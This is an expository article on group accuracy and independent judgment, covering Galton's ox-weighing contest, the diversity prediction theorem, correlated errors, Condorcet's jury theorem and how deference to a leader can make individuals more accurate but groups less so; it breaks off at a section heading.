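# Independent judgment and the accuracy of groups

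## What group accuracy means, and what it means to judge independently

Group accuracy is how close a group's pooled answer comes to the truth. The pooled answer may be the average or median of the members' opinions, the result of a vote, or a view they settle on together. The subject is popularly called "the wisdom of crowds", and its basic finding is that a group can come closer to the truth than most of its members do, provided that their mistakes are not all in the same direction. People who copy one another, follow the same leader or learn from the same source tend to make the same mistakes. But people also tend to copy those who know more than they do, which often helps them be right. Much of the research is about which effect is larger, and when.

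The standard example comes from the West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition in Plymouth, where visitors could pay sixpence for a card and write on it what they thought a fat ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the roughly 800 cards, discarded thirteen as defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787. In *Vox Populi*, a short article in *Nature*, Galton (1907) gave the median guess as 1,207 lb and the true weight as 1,198 lb, so the median was 9 lb, or 0.8 per cent, too high.

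Those figures are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers at University College London and found that the ox had weighed 1,197 lb and that the median guess was 1,208 lb, an error of 11 lb. Galton's handwritten draft had the right median and error but the wrong weight, so the three figures were inconsistent. In the published version, the last digit of the median was changed instead of the weight. The mean guess, which Galton published only after a reader asked about it, was 1,197 lb, exactly the ox's weight.

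The individual guesses were much worse. A quarter of the entrants guessed 1,162 lb or less, another quarter guessed 1,236 lb or more, and the standard deviation was about 62 lb. Only one entrant guessed the true weight exactly, and interpolating in Galton's table of percentiles suggests that only about one in eight came within 11 lb of it.

This result is easy to overstate, because there was only one ox and the mean matched its weight exactly partly by luck. Galton preferred the median on democratic grounds, because a majority of voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low, and the reader who favoured the mean already knew the ox's weight. The crowd was also unusual. In *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, a letter to *Nature* from Cornwall, where such competitions were popular, Perry-Coste (1907) objected that the great majority of entrants were probably butchers, farmers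 and others who worked with cattle and judged the weight of live animals as part of their job.

The entrants may not have judged independently. Galton described their guesses as "uninfluenced by oratory", but he supposed that some entrants had used whatever information they could pick up. He also noticed that the low guesses were further from the middle than the high ones, and wondered whether the entrants had relied on a small number of methods or formulas. If so, people who never spoke to each other at the show may still have made the same mistakes.

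### Estimates, votes and discoveries

Groups do more than estimate quantities such as the weight of an ox. They also choose between two answers (guilty or innocent, build or buy) and look for theories and solutions that nobody yet has. In a review of the field, *The network science of collective intelligence*, Centola (2022) points out that research on estimates and votes developed separately from research on problem-solving. Researchers in the first tradition came to see communication as a possible source of error, while those in the second came to see it as almost indispensable.

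When a group averages its estimates, a guess that is 30 lb too high cancels one that is 30 lb too low. For the average to be accurate, the group needs errors that fall on both sides of the truth and are not correlated. Talking does not necessarily make the average less accurate. Suppose everyone hears everyone else's estimate and adopts the average. The average stays the same, and the typical member is now closer to the truth. In *The Crowd Classification Problem*, Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) interpret the experiments as showing that exchanging estimates is likely to improve the average itself, as long as people first form their own opinions and then take part on equal terms.

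Mutual influence is a bigger problem when groups vote. The French mathematician Condorcet published the classical result, the jury theorem, in 1785: if each voter is more likely than not to pick the right one of two answers, and voters choose independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. But voters who influence one another cannot meet in the middle, because they have to choose one option or the other. They drift towards one side, usually the one that already had more votes, because people in the majority seldom change their minds and most of those who switch come from the minority.

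Becker and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented committee that must decide whether to buy a piece of software for $100,000 or have its own staff build it. Building would cost less, so the committee should build. At first, the members' average estimate of the building cost is $132,500, and 60 per cent of them vote to buy. After they discuss their estimates, the average falls to $120,000, which is closer to the truth, but 80 per cent now vote to buy. Some members whose estimates were below $100,000 raised them above that figure, towards the group's average, while those with the highest estimates lowered them but stayed above $100,000. Becker and colleagues found this pattern, in which discussion improves the average estimate but worsens the vote, in a new dataset and in their reanalysis of three older ones. They advise keeping people independent if the group must vote, and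 letting them learn from each other if it can decide in some other way.

Discovery is different again, because there is often nothing to average. Doctors with two rival theories of a disease gain nothing by splitting the difference, but one person who finds the right theory may be enough if the rest can recognise it. For that to happen, somebody has to try an approach that can lead to the right theory. If twenty researchers all use the same hopeless approach, they will fail even if their mistakes are perfectly uncorrelated.

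So the independence that matters for discovery is closer to variety, with people trying different things for long enough to see what comes of them. Centola describes each problem-solver as choosing between exploring (working out something new) and exploiting (copying the best solution in view). Copying brings an immediate improvement, but if everyone does it the group may stop at the first decent solution. He concludes that on difficult problems groups usually do better when solutions spread slowly between members. This is not settled, and *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) describes a long-running debate in which some studies favour slow networks and others favour fast ones. The models behind Centola's conclusion also assume that people can see how well their neighbours' solutions perform. That assumption is reasonable for a data science competition with a scoreboard,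 but much less so for a young science in which nobody yet knows what a good result would look like.

### Three meanings of "independent"

Discussions of group judgment use the word "independent" in at least three ways. It can mean that people's errors are uncorrelated, so knowing one person's error doesn't help you predict another's. It can mean that each person judged without seeing what the others thought. And it can mean that each person reached a judgment from the evidence rather than by taking somebody's word for it. These three conditions often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse.

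In the statistical sense, independence concerns errors rather than opinions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, consider two competent jurors in a criminal trial. If one thinks the defendant is guilty, the other probably does too, because both are fairly good at detecting guilt. Their opinions are correlated, as one would hope. Condorcet's theorem requires that once we know whether the defendant did it, we can learn nothing more about one juror's opinion from the other's.

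Keeping people apart does not ensure that their judgments are independent. Two nurses who have never met will both give the wrong dose if they learned it from the same mistaken textbook. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of jurors who think better of the defendant when the sun is shining. The weather can push all their verdicts in the same direction even if the jurors never speak to each other. Good evidence can have the same effect when it happens to mislead. If a pregnancy test gives a rare false negative, every doctor on a team who reads it will sensibly conclude that the woman is not pregnant, and having ten more doctors read the same test would not help.

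One response is to redescribe the problem so that judgments are independent again. Dietrich and Spiekermann do this by holding fixed the true answer and everything that influences more than one person (the weather, the test result, the testimony all the jurors heard). *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) does something similar, and counts shared deliberation among the common influences. Only each person's private noise then varies, and that noise is plausibly independent. But if the test is misleading, each doctor is more likely to be wrong than right, and a large group of such doctors judging independently will almost always be wrong. The shared mistake now violates the competence assumption instead of the independence assumption, and the group is no more accurate than before.

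Contact does not always lead people to make the same errors. Two friends planning a mountain walk might agree that one will study the map and the other will ask at the village shop. Their errors would then have different sources, whereas if they had not talked, both might have used the map. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment by Navajas and colleagues in which one minute of discussion in small groups made the pooled answer more accurate than that of people who judged alone. The discussion may still have made their errors more correlated, but if so, it helped accuracy more than the correlation hurt it.

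Reasoning for oneself is different from both of the other meanings. Two patients in different towns each believe what their own doctor says about salt. Neither has reasoned about it, but their errors are no more correlated than the doctors' errors are. A student who reads a published proof and checks every line has seen someone else's answer, but she believes the theorem because she understands the proof herself. The members of the team with the faulty pregnancy test may all have reasoned flawlessly for themselves and still reached the same false conclusion.

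The independence of people's errors is what matters when their estimates or votes are pooled. Judging without seeing other people's answers is one way to keep errors independent, and an organiser can enforce it with sealed envelopes. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer, 2012) describes independence in this sense, as something that excludes or limits communication, imitation and herding. Reasoning for oneself is harder to enforce and check. It matters most for discovery, because a person who only adopts other people's conclusions is unlikely to add a new theory.

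### Deference

A driver hears a rattle under her car and, from the sound, is 80 per cent sure that it is a loose heat shield. Her cousin, who has been a mechanic for twenty years, listens and says that it is a wheel bearing. She knows how often each of them has been right about cars, so she lowers her confidence in the heat shield to 20 per cent and books a repair for the bearing.

This is deference, which means adopting someone else's view in place of one's own, or giving it extra weight, because one thinks that person is more likely to be right. The 80 per cent is her *independent impression*, what she would believe from her own evidence and reasoning before giving any weight to what others believe. The 20 per cent is her *all-things-considered view*, what she believes after giving their opinions appropriate weight. She can consistently hold both, but it would be foolish to book the repair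 based on the first. If her cousin explains that a bad bearing gets louder in corners, and she goes out and hears that it does, her independent impression changes too, because she now has a reason to agree with him besides his word.

The term "independent impression" comes from internet forums rather than from statistics. *Independent impression*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, traces it to a commenter on the blog *Overcoming Bias* who complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before she had considered everyone else's. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested this one. The economist Robin Hanson saw the value of the distinction but doubted that it was sharp. He asked whether a fact he had just looked up in an encyclopedia was his impression or his belief. Almost everything anyone knows rests on somebody's word at some point,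 so an independent impression is independent of only some people's opinions.

This rough distinction becomes useful when a third person is involved. Suppose a neighbour who has already spoken to the mechanic also hears the rattle and asks the driver what she thinks. If she says only "wheel bearing", he will count her answer as a second opinion, although it rests on the mechanic's. He won't learn that her own evidence pointed the other way, so he will think he knows more than he does. The driver has made no mistake, and her all-things-considered view is probably the best she could have.

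The same thing can happen to a whole crowd. Suppose the best butcher in Plymouth usually misses by 20 lb, and he says his guess aloud. Most entrants would do well to copy him, since half of them were off by considerably more. But if all 787 copy him, the mean and the median both equal his guess, and the crowd is off by 20 lb, whereas its median had been off by 11 lb and its mean by nothing. As Dietrich and Spiekermann put it, a majority that blindly follows one opinion leader is no wiser than the leader. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) concludes from a model of voting that a leader's reliability can itself make Condorcet's theorem fail, because it gives voters a reason to follow.

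Deference can also make a group more accurate. If the visitors to the show had never seen a cow and had all guessed far too low, copying the butcher would have improved both their own guesses and the crowd's answer. So a person who becomes more accurate by deferring may make her group either more or less accurate, and the question is what determines which.

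## How independent errors cancel and shared errors do not

Whether a crowd gains or loses by copying its most accurate member depends on how much of each person's error is independent and how much is shared with everyone else, because averaging reduces only the independent part.

### What averaging removes

Suppose that the visitors to a cattle show all use the same rule of thumb, which comes out 30 lb too heavy for this breed. On top of that, each visitor misjudges the animal in her own way. These individual errors are zero on average, and their standard deviation is 60 lb. Each estimate is then

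truth + b + e

where b is the shared bias of 30 lb and e is the visitor's own error, with variance σ² (60 squared, or 3,600). When n visitors average their estimates, the truth and the bias come through unchanged, because the average of n copies of a number is that number. The individual errors do change. If they are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The expected squared error of the average is therefore

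b² + σ²/n

For one visitor this is 900 + 3,600 = 4,500, and the typical error is the square root of that, about 67 lb. For four visitors the typical error is 42 lb, for a hundred it is 31 lb, and for a million it is 30 lb. Most of the gain comes from the first few people. Beyond a hundred, adding more people barely reduces the error, while correcting the rule of thumb would cut a hundred visitors' typical error from 31 lb to 6 lb.

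### Diversity in a single set of estimates

That formula describes what to expect over many shows. There is also an exact identity for any single set of estimates, however people arrived at them. It is known as the diversity prediction theorem, and Mavrodiev and colleagues cite it from the social scientist Scott Page:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

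The variance here measures how far the estimates lie from their own average, so anyone can compute it without knowing the truth.

Suppose three people guess that a drive will take 40, 55 and 70 minutes, and it takes 50. Their average guess is 55, which is 5 minutes off, so its squared error is 25. Their individual squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. The guesses lie 15, 0 and 15 minutes from their own average, so their variance is (225 + 0 + 225)/3 = 150. Subtracting this variance from the average individual squared error gives the squared error of the average guess, 175 − 150 = 25.

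To see why this always works, let m be the average estimate and T the truth. An estimate x misses the truth by (x − m) + (m − T), and the square of that is (x − m)² + (m − T)² + 2(x − m)(m − T). When we average over the group, the first term becomes the variance, the second stays the same, and the third disappears because the differences x − m add up to zero. So the average squared error equals the variance plus the squared error of the average, and moving the variance to the other side gives the theorem. The proof doesn't require the estimates to be independent or accurate.

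The squared error of a group's average guess is therefore never larger than the average squared error of its members' guesses. Most members can still be closer to the truth than the group's average, because a few huge misses can greatly raise the members' average squared error. If four people correctly guess 50 minutes and a fifth guesses 100, the average is 60, so four of the five were closer than the average.

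Mavrodiev and colleagues describe an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which students in Zurich answered questions about geography and crime. Most of the estimates were low, but a few were very high. The mean was closer to the truth than the individuals' first estimates in only 21.3 per cent of cases. Averaging the logarithms of the estimates, which reduces the effect of the very high ones, raised this to 77.1 per cent.

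Adding diversity can make a group less accurate, though people often take the theorem as a reason to add it because a unit of variance counts as much in the formula as a unit of individual accuracy. Changing somebody's estimate usually changes both terms. Suppose the person who guessed 70 minutes had guessed 100. The variance rises from 150 to 650, but the average squared error rises from 175 to 875, and the group's answer moves from 55 to 65 minutes, further from the truth.

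Suppose instead that the person who guessed 55 had guessed 40. Her error grows from 5 minutes to 10, but the group's answer is now exactly 50, because her error offsets the error of the person who guessed 70. Both changes made the group more diverse and its members less accurate. Only the second improved the group's answer, and nobody could have known which change would do so without knowing how long the drive takes.

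The spread of a group's estimates is a poor guide to whether the group has the kind of diversity that makes it accurate. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), a study of pooled forecasts by AI language models, defines this kind of diversity as weakly correlated errors. Measuring that correlation requires many questions with known answers.

### Correlated errors and the effective number of judges

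The visitors' individual errors were independent by assumption. Suppose instead that any two visitors' errors have a correlation of ρ, perhaps because they heard some of the same gossip about the ox. The variance of a sum contains one term for each person and one for each ordered pair of people. With n people there are n personal terms, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) pair terms, each equal to ρσ². Adding them up and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

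σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

A group of 100 has 100 personal terms but 9,900 pair terms, so even a weak correlation matters a lot. The variance of the group's average can also be written as ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. As the group grows, the second part shrinks towards zero while the first stays the same, so if ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρσ².

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be as precise as this one. Setting the variance above equal to σ²/m and solving for m gives

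n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With n = 100 and ρ = 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so a hundred people are worth about 4.8 independent judges. Adding more people at this correlation can't raise that number above 1/ρ, or 5. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same limit for panels of equally correlated judges. The first five people are worth 2.8 independent judges, and the next 95 add only 2.

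| Correlation ρ | 5 people | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

A correlation of 0.01 between members' errors would be very hard to notice by comparing two people's records. It makes little difference in a group of ten, but it makes the average of 100 people's estimates only about as accurate as the average of 50 people whose errors are independent.

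The classic analysis is Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). They considered a decision maker who consults several sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution, and asked how much uncertainty remains afterwards. Broomell and Budescu (2009) explain in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* that Clemen and Winkler then worked out how many independent experts would leave the same uncertainty, which gives the formula above when the experts are equally correlated. Clemen and Winkler described the resulting upper limits on precision as "remarkably low".

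Clemen and Winkler also looked at what information is worth to someone making a decision. When sources are positively dependent, the value of each extra one can drop quickly, and even an unlimited number can be worth considerably less than knowing the answer. A farmer deciding whether to cut hay today may learn a lot from one weather forecaster, but consulting fifty others who use the same weather model will not bring her much closer to knowing whether it will rain.

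The formula assumes that every pair of people is equally correlated, which is rarely true. If everyone's errors have the same variance, though, the formula still works with the average correlation over all pairs. Influence that stays local therefore does much less damage than a single source that reaches everyone. Suppose 10,000 people consist of 5,000 married couples, and each person's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with their spouse's and none with anyone else's. The group is then worth about 6,700 independent judges. If the correlation were 0.5 between everyone, it would be worth about 2.

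The effective number also leaves out any shared bias that is the same every time. A hundred visitors with independent errors count as 100 judges even if a shared rule of thumb adds 30 lb to every guess. Whether a shared error appears as bias or as correlation depends partly on how many occasions one looks at. Gossip about the ox might push everyone's guess up at one show and down at the next. Over many shows this appears as a correlation, but on any one day it acts as a shared bias, and averaging that day's guesses cannot remove it.

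It is difficult to estimate ρ for real experts because most published correlations are between their opinions, not their errors. Broomell and Budescu cite studies in which experts' judgments correlated at 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. They take these figures to suggest that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile. They may be right, but opinions can be highly correlated when errors are not, as with the two competent jurors in the criminal trial. If 0.9 were put into the formula as an error correlation, any number of experts would appear to be worth barely more than one, which could be far too pessimistic.

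In 1978 the psychologist Robin Hogarth published a formula that uses the correlation between group members' opinions to calculate how much more strongly their average correlates with the truth than a typical member's opinion does. In one study, thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine estimated how many pages it had sold in different years, each working from the same five pieces of information. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60 with one another. By Hogarth's formula, the average of all thirteen estimates would correlate with the truth only about 1.26 times as strongly as a typical individual's.

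Researchers can measure how correlated judges' errors are when they can check the answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) does this for nine AI models and finds that together they are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Among human forecasters, Douven notes that in large datasets of professional forecasts, the mean or median is often only modestly more accurate than a forecaster picked at random. Correlated errors would explain this, though they may not be the only reason.

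### Voting with independent errors

Condorcet's jury theorem covers votes between two options, where each answer is either right or wrong and there are no large and small errors to average. The original version assumes that voters are independent and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. It also assumes, according to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), that all voters are equally competent and that everyone votes for exactly one of exactly two options.

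If each voter is independently right with probability p, the chance that a majority is right is the sum of the chances of each possible correct majority. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) writes this as the sum of C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ over every number of correct votes i above n/2, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i voters from n. With three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right 21.6 per cent of the time (0.6³) and exactly two are right 43.2 per cent of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. This rises to about 75 per cent with 11 voters and about 98 per cent with 101.

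The votes behave like tosses of a coin that lands on the right answer 60 per cent of the time. The more tosses, the closer the share of right answers comes to 60 per cent, and the less likely it is to fall below half. Groups of less competent voters must be much larger to be as reliable. If each voter is right only 51 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 58 per cent of the time, and it takes about 10,000 voters to reach 98 per cent.

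By the same arithmetic, if competence is below one half, a single voter does better than any larger jury with an odd number of members. When each voter is right 40 per cent of the time, a jury of three has a correct majority 35 per cent of the time, a jury of 11 about 25 per cent, and a jury of 101 about 2 per cent. Adding people does not correct a shared bias either, but an average with a bias of 30 lb stays 30 lb off as the crowd grows, while the majority's chance of being wrong approaches 100 per cent.

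Real voters differ in competence, but the conclusion about very large groups still holds if the voters are independent and their average competence stays above one half by some fixed margin. Arrhenius and Markström also report an older result that, for a given average above one half, a majority is least likely to be right when the jurors are equally competent. Three jurors who are each right 70 per cent of the time reach a correct majority about 78 per cent of the time. If two are always right and the third is right only 10 per cent of the time, the average is still 70 per cent, but the majority is always right. As they point out, this happens because the two best jurors outvote the worst one, so it is a poor argument for variety in competence.

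Adding weaker members to a strong group can make it less accurate. An expert who is right 90 per cent of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two independent colleagues who are each right 60 per cent of the time, because the majority is right only 79 per cent of the time. If her colleagues are each right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right 93 per cent of the time and does better than she would alone. So independence alone does not guarantee that a vote will improve accuracy, and a group that knows which member is the expert may do better to follow her.

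### When voters share their evidence

A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another's votes, but they can still share a source of error, like the nurses who learned from the same mistaken textbook. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* explains why such common causes usually produce a positive correlation. If one juror gets the verdict wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, which makes it more likely that the others got it wrong too.

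Suppose that in 75 per cent of trials the evidence points the right way, and each juror has a 70 per cent chance of being right. In the other 25 per cent the evidence is misleading, and each juror has a 30 per cent chance of being right. Overall, each juror is right 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60 per cent of the time, like the independent voters above. Within each kind of trial, the jurors' errors are independent.

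| Jurors | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 75% |

In small juries the shared evidence hardly matters, because the jurors' individual mistakes are still the main problem. In large juries those mistakes cancel and the jury follows the shared evidence, so it is right in the 75 per cent of trials where that evidence is good and wrong in the rest. No jury of this kind, however large, does better than 11 independent jurors.

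*Odds Law* (2026) states the general rule that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that circumstances leave each voter more likely to be wrong than right. The effective number of judges gives a rough idea of where the group's accuracy levels off. In the example, the correlation between two jurors' being right is 0.125, so by that measure the jury can never be worth more than eight independent voters. Nine independent voters would be right 73 per cent of the time, which is close to the jury's actual limit of 75 per cent.

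In 1993, Krishna Ladha modelled juries whose votes are independent once a random common factor is fixed. According to Braha and de Aguiar's review in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), he found that a majority can still outperform a single voter under broad conditions, though its advantage shrinks as the correlation between votes rises.

Dietrich and Spiekermann built a more general theorem on the same idea in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013). Dietrich had argued in 2008, as *Jury Theorems* reports, that fixing all the common influences restores independence but leaves voters incompetent whenever those influences mislead. The 2013 theorem allows for this by assuming only that voters tend to be competent. In the example, this means that a competence of 70 per cent must be at least as common as one of 30 per cent, and the same must hold for every other pair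 of values equally far above and below one half. Larger groups are then still at least as reliable as smaller ones, but they don't become infallible. Their reliability approaches the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

In Condorcet's version, a group can make up for almost any failing of its voters by adding more of them, so educating them or giving them better evidence seems unnecessary. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's version, adding voters can only make the group as accurate as its evidence allows. If better forensic work raised the share of trials with good evidence from 75 to 85 per cent, a very large jury would be right 85 per cent of the time instead of 75, an improvement that extra jurors could not achieve.

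The limit would disappear if each new voter brought her own evidence. *Jury Theorems* gives the example of doctors who each run a separate test for a virus on the same patient. If the tests err independently, enough of them will show whether the patient has the virus. But something about the patient's body might distort every test, in which case the doctors still share a source of error.

A positive correlation does not always impose a ceiling, either. Ladha had shown in 1992 that what matters for a large group is the average correlation over all pairs of voters. As Arrhenius and Markström set out his result, the chance of a correct majority is at least

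d²/(s² + d²)

where d is how far the expected number of correct votes exceeds half the group, and s² is the variance of the number of correct votes. Positive correlation raises s² and so lowers this guarantee. If the average correlation shrinks towards zero as the group grows, though, the guarantee approaches certainty. Marcus Pivato later showed that this can happen in social networks where people mostly influence those near them, as with the married couples above.

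Ladha's guarantee can be well below a group's actual accuracy. For 101 independent voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, it guarantees a correct majority at least 81 per cent of the time, but the actual figure is 98. The guarantee has to be low because correlations between pairs of voters do not fully determine how often a majority is right. If three jurors are each right 60 per cent of the time, with no correlation between any two of them, their majority can be right anywhere from 52 to 84 per cent of the time. In the worst case, exactly one juror is right in 48 per cent of trials, exactly two in 24 per cent and all three in 28 per cent. In the best case, exactly two are right in 72 per cent of trials, all three in 12 per cent and none in 16 per cent.

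Kaniovski (2008) studied this ambiguity and found a family of cases where correlation has no effect on a jury's accuracy. In another version of his model, positive correlation lowers accuracy, and enlarging a positively correlated jury can make it less accurate until it passes a certain size. So a measured correlation is a good reason to doubt a large majority, but knowing how much to doubt it requires more information.

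### Errors that offset one another

A group can do better than independence when its members tend to err in opposite directions, because their errors cancel more often than independent errors would. In the formula for the variance of an average, a negative ρ makes the result smaller than σ²/n. If two judges' errors have a correlation of −0.5, their average has the same variance as the average of four independent judges. If the correlation is −1, their average is exactly right apart from any shared bias.

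Errors can cancel even when they have the same source. A balance with one arm slightly longer than the other will make a bag of flour seem too heavy in one pan and too light in the other. Weighing the bag once in each pan and averaging the results gives very nearly the right weight, while weighing it twice in the same pan repeats the error.

Arrhenius and Markström describe a jury in which the smallest possible majority votes correctly every time, and every combination of jurors is equally likely to form that majority. With 101 jurors, exactly 51 are right in each trial, so the jury is always right even though each juror is right only about 50.5 per cent of the time. If jurors of the same competence voted independently, the majority would be correct about 54 per cent of the time.

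The correlation between any two of these jurors is only −0.01, which is the lowest it can be. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* gives the lowest correlation that n equally correlated judges can have as −1/(n − 1), since the variance of a sum cannot be negative. This limit is −0.5 for three people and −0.01 for 101. It gets closer to zero as the group grows because two people can err in opposite directions, but a third who errs must err in the same direction as one of them.

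Negatively correlated errors seem to be rare in practice, and no jury could arrange for exactly 51 of its members to be right. Negative correlation between groups is more plausible. Braha and de Aguiar summarise Ladha's 1992 work as including cases in which groups of voters err in opposite directions and the majority becomes more accurate, even though some voters are poorly informed. Readers of two rival newspapers might be an example, if one paper exaggerates what the other plays down. Arrhenius and Markström raise the possibility of choosing jurors with different moral outlooks to lower the correlation between them, but leave open whether it would work.

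Looking for less correlated errors is usually more realistic than looking for independent ones. Hogarth concluded that an expert who lowers the average correlation within a group can be a better addition than one with a better individual record. Suppose someone has an adviser whose typical error is 10 and can add one of two others. The first candidate is just as accurate but trained with the current adviser, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The second has a typical error of 12, but her errors are independent of the current adviser's. Averaging the current adviser's estimates with the first candidate's gives a typical error of 9.5, while averaging them with the second's gives 7.8.

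## When deferring makes each person more accurate and the group less

A second adviser whose errors are independent of the first adviser's is useful only if she reports her own judgment. If she defers to him, she repeats his errors instead of making her own, even when deferring makes her answer more accurate.

### A leader and a hundred followers

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A hundred people estimate some quantity, and their errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 10. A leader, who is not one of the hundred, has a standard deviation of only 4, and his error is unrelated to theirs. Everyone hears his estimate, and each person reports w times his estimate plus (1 − w) times her own. Her expected squared error is

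16w² + 100(1 − w)²

This is smallest when w = 100/116, or about 0.86. Deferring that much cuts her typical error from 10 to 3.7, slightly less than the leader's.

When someone averages the hundred reports, the variance of the followers' own errors falls from 100 to 1, but the leader's error is the same in every report and stays at full strength. The expected squared error of the group's average is therefore

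16w² + (1 − w)²

At w = 0.86, each member has done what is best for her own accuracy, but the group's average has a typical error of about 3.5, compared with 1 if no one deferred. By the formula for the effective number of judges, the hundred reports are now equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

The group's average is most accurate when w is about 0.06, which gives an error of 0.97. The leader's estimate carries as much information as those of about six ordinary members (100/16 = 6.25), so it should get about 6/106 of the weight. His followers give it far more because each compares his accuracy with her own, rather than with the accuracy of the average of all hundred members.

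Now suppose the followers share a bias of 5, perhaps from a common rule of thumb, and the leader doesn't have it. The group's mean squared error is 26 with no deference and 16 if everyone repeats the leader. It is lowest, at about 9.9, when w is about 0.62. The table gives typical errors instead of squared ones.

| Weight on the leader | One unbiased follower | Average of 100 unbiased followers | Average of 100 followers with a shared bias of 5 |
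|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 5.10 |
| 0.06 | 9.4 | 0.97 | 4.80 |
| 0.62 | 4.5 | 2.51 | 3.15 |
| 0.86 | 3.7 | 3.45 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

There is a general condition behind these figures. Let G be the mean squared error of the followers' average when nobody defers, and L the leader's mean squared error. If the leader is unbiased and his error is unrelated to theirs, deference with weight w improves the group's answer when w²L + (1 − w)²G is less than G, which simplifies to

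w < 2G/(G + L)

The best weight is G/(G + L), half that limit. For the unbiased followers, G is 1 and L is 16, so any weight above 0.12 makes the group less accurate. For the biased ones, G is 26 and the limit is above 1, so any amount of deference is better than none. Whether a group should follow a leader therefore depends on both his record and how accurate the group's average would be without him.

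The best weight also depends on whether the leader shares the group's bias. If his estimates also run 5 too high, the group's answer keeps that bias whatever weight he gets, and the best weight goes back to 0.06. Followers therefore gain a lot from a leader who doesn't share their bias, but very little from one who is only more precise.

The followers in the example can act on their all-things-considered views without making the group less accurate, as long as they report their independent impressions to whoever does the averaging. If they report their all-things-considered views instead, and all give the leader's estimate the same known weight, the organiser can subtract the leader's share and recover the average of their independent impressions. This is harder in practice because real followers defer by different amounts and seldom say how much.

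### How much copying a majority can withstand

A vote contains less information than an estimate, so copying is harder to undo. In 1989 the statistician Philip Boland extended Condorcet's jury theorem to voters who partly depend on one another, and a simple case shows how much dependence a large majority can survive. Suppose each voter is right with probability p when she judges for herself, and with probability c she copies a leader who does not vote. When the leader is wrong, only voters who judged for themselves can be right, so each voter's chance of being right is (1 − c)p. For a large majority to overrule him, that has to exceed one half, which means that

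c < 1 − 1/(2p)

If voters copy their leader too often, a very large electorate is right exactly as often as the leader. For voters who are right 60 per cent of the time on their own, this happens when they copy the leader in more than a sixth of cases. The limit is about 29 per cent of cases for voters who are right 70 per cent of the time, but only 2 per cent for voters who are right 51 per cent of the time.

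In smaller groups, less copying is enough to reduce the majority's accuracy. Suppose 101 voters and their leader are each right 60 per cent of the time. If voters copy the leader in a tenth of cases, the majority is right about 91 per cent of the time instead of 98. If they copy him in three tenths of cases, it is right only about 62 per cent of the time. Each voter is still right 60 per cent of the time, so nobody would notice the decline by looking at individual records.

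The limit does not depend on how reliable the leader is. If he is right 80 per cent of the time and voters always copy him, each voter's accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent, but a large electorate's accuracy falls from nearly 100 per cent to 80. Voters have more reason to copy a more reliable leader, however, so they are more likely to exceed the limit.

Estlund's *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (1994) asked whether common influences of this kind necessarily make the theorem fail. If they do, Estlund noted, it will fail for many voters in any democracy, since parties and the national press reach so many of them. According to Hazlett's *Preferring Non-Testimonial Belief is a Social Virtue*, Estlund answered that voters may defer to a leader as long as they do not defer blindly. A voter who defers must be more likely to be right than the leader's advice.

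Voters can be more accurate than the leader they follow if they screen his advice. Suppose the leader is right 70 per cent of the time, and each voter accepts his good advice 90 per cent of the time and rejects his bad advice 40 per cent of the time. Each voter is then right 75 per cent of the time. Yet the majority vote of a large group is right only about 70 per cent of the time, because most voters still follow the leader when he is wrong. If each voter rejected bad advice 55 per cent of the time, the majority would almost always be right, provided the voters checked the advice independently. A large group therefore does better than the leader only if most voters reject his advice when it is wrong, even if each voter is more accurate than he is.

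### Whether followers add evidence

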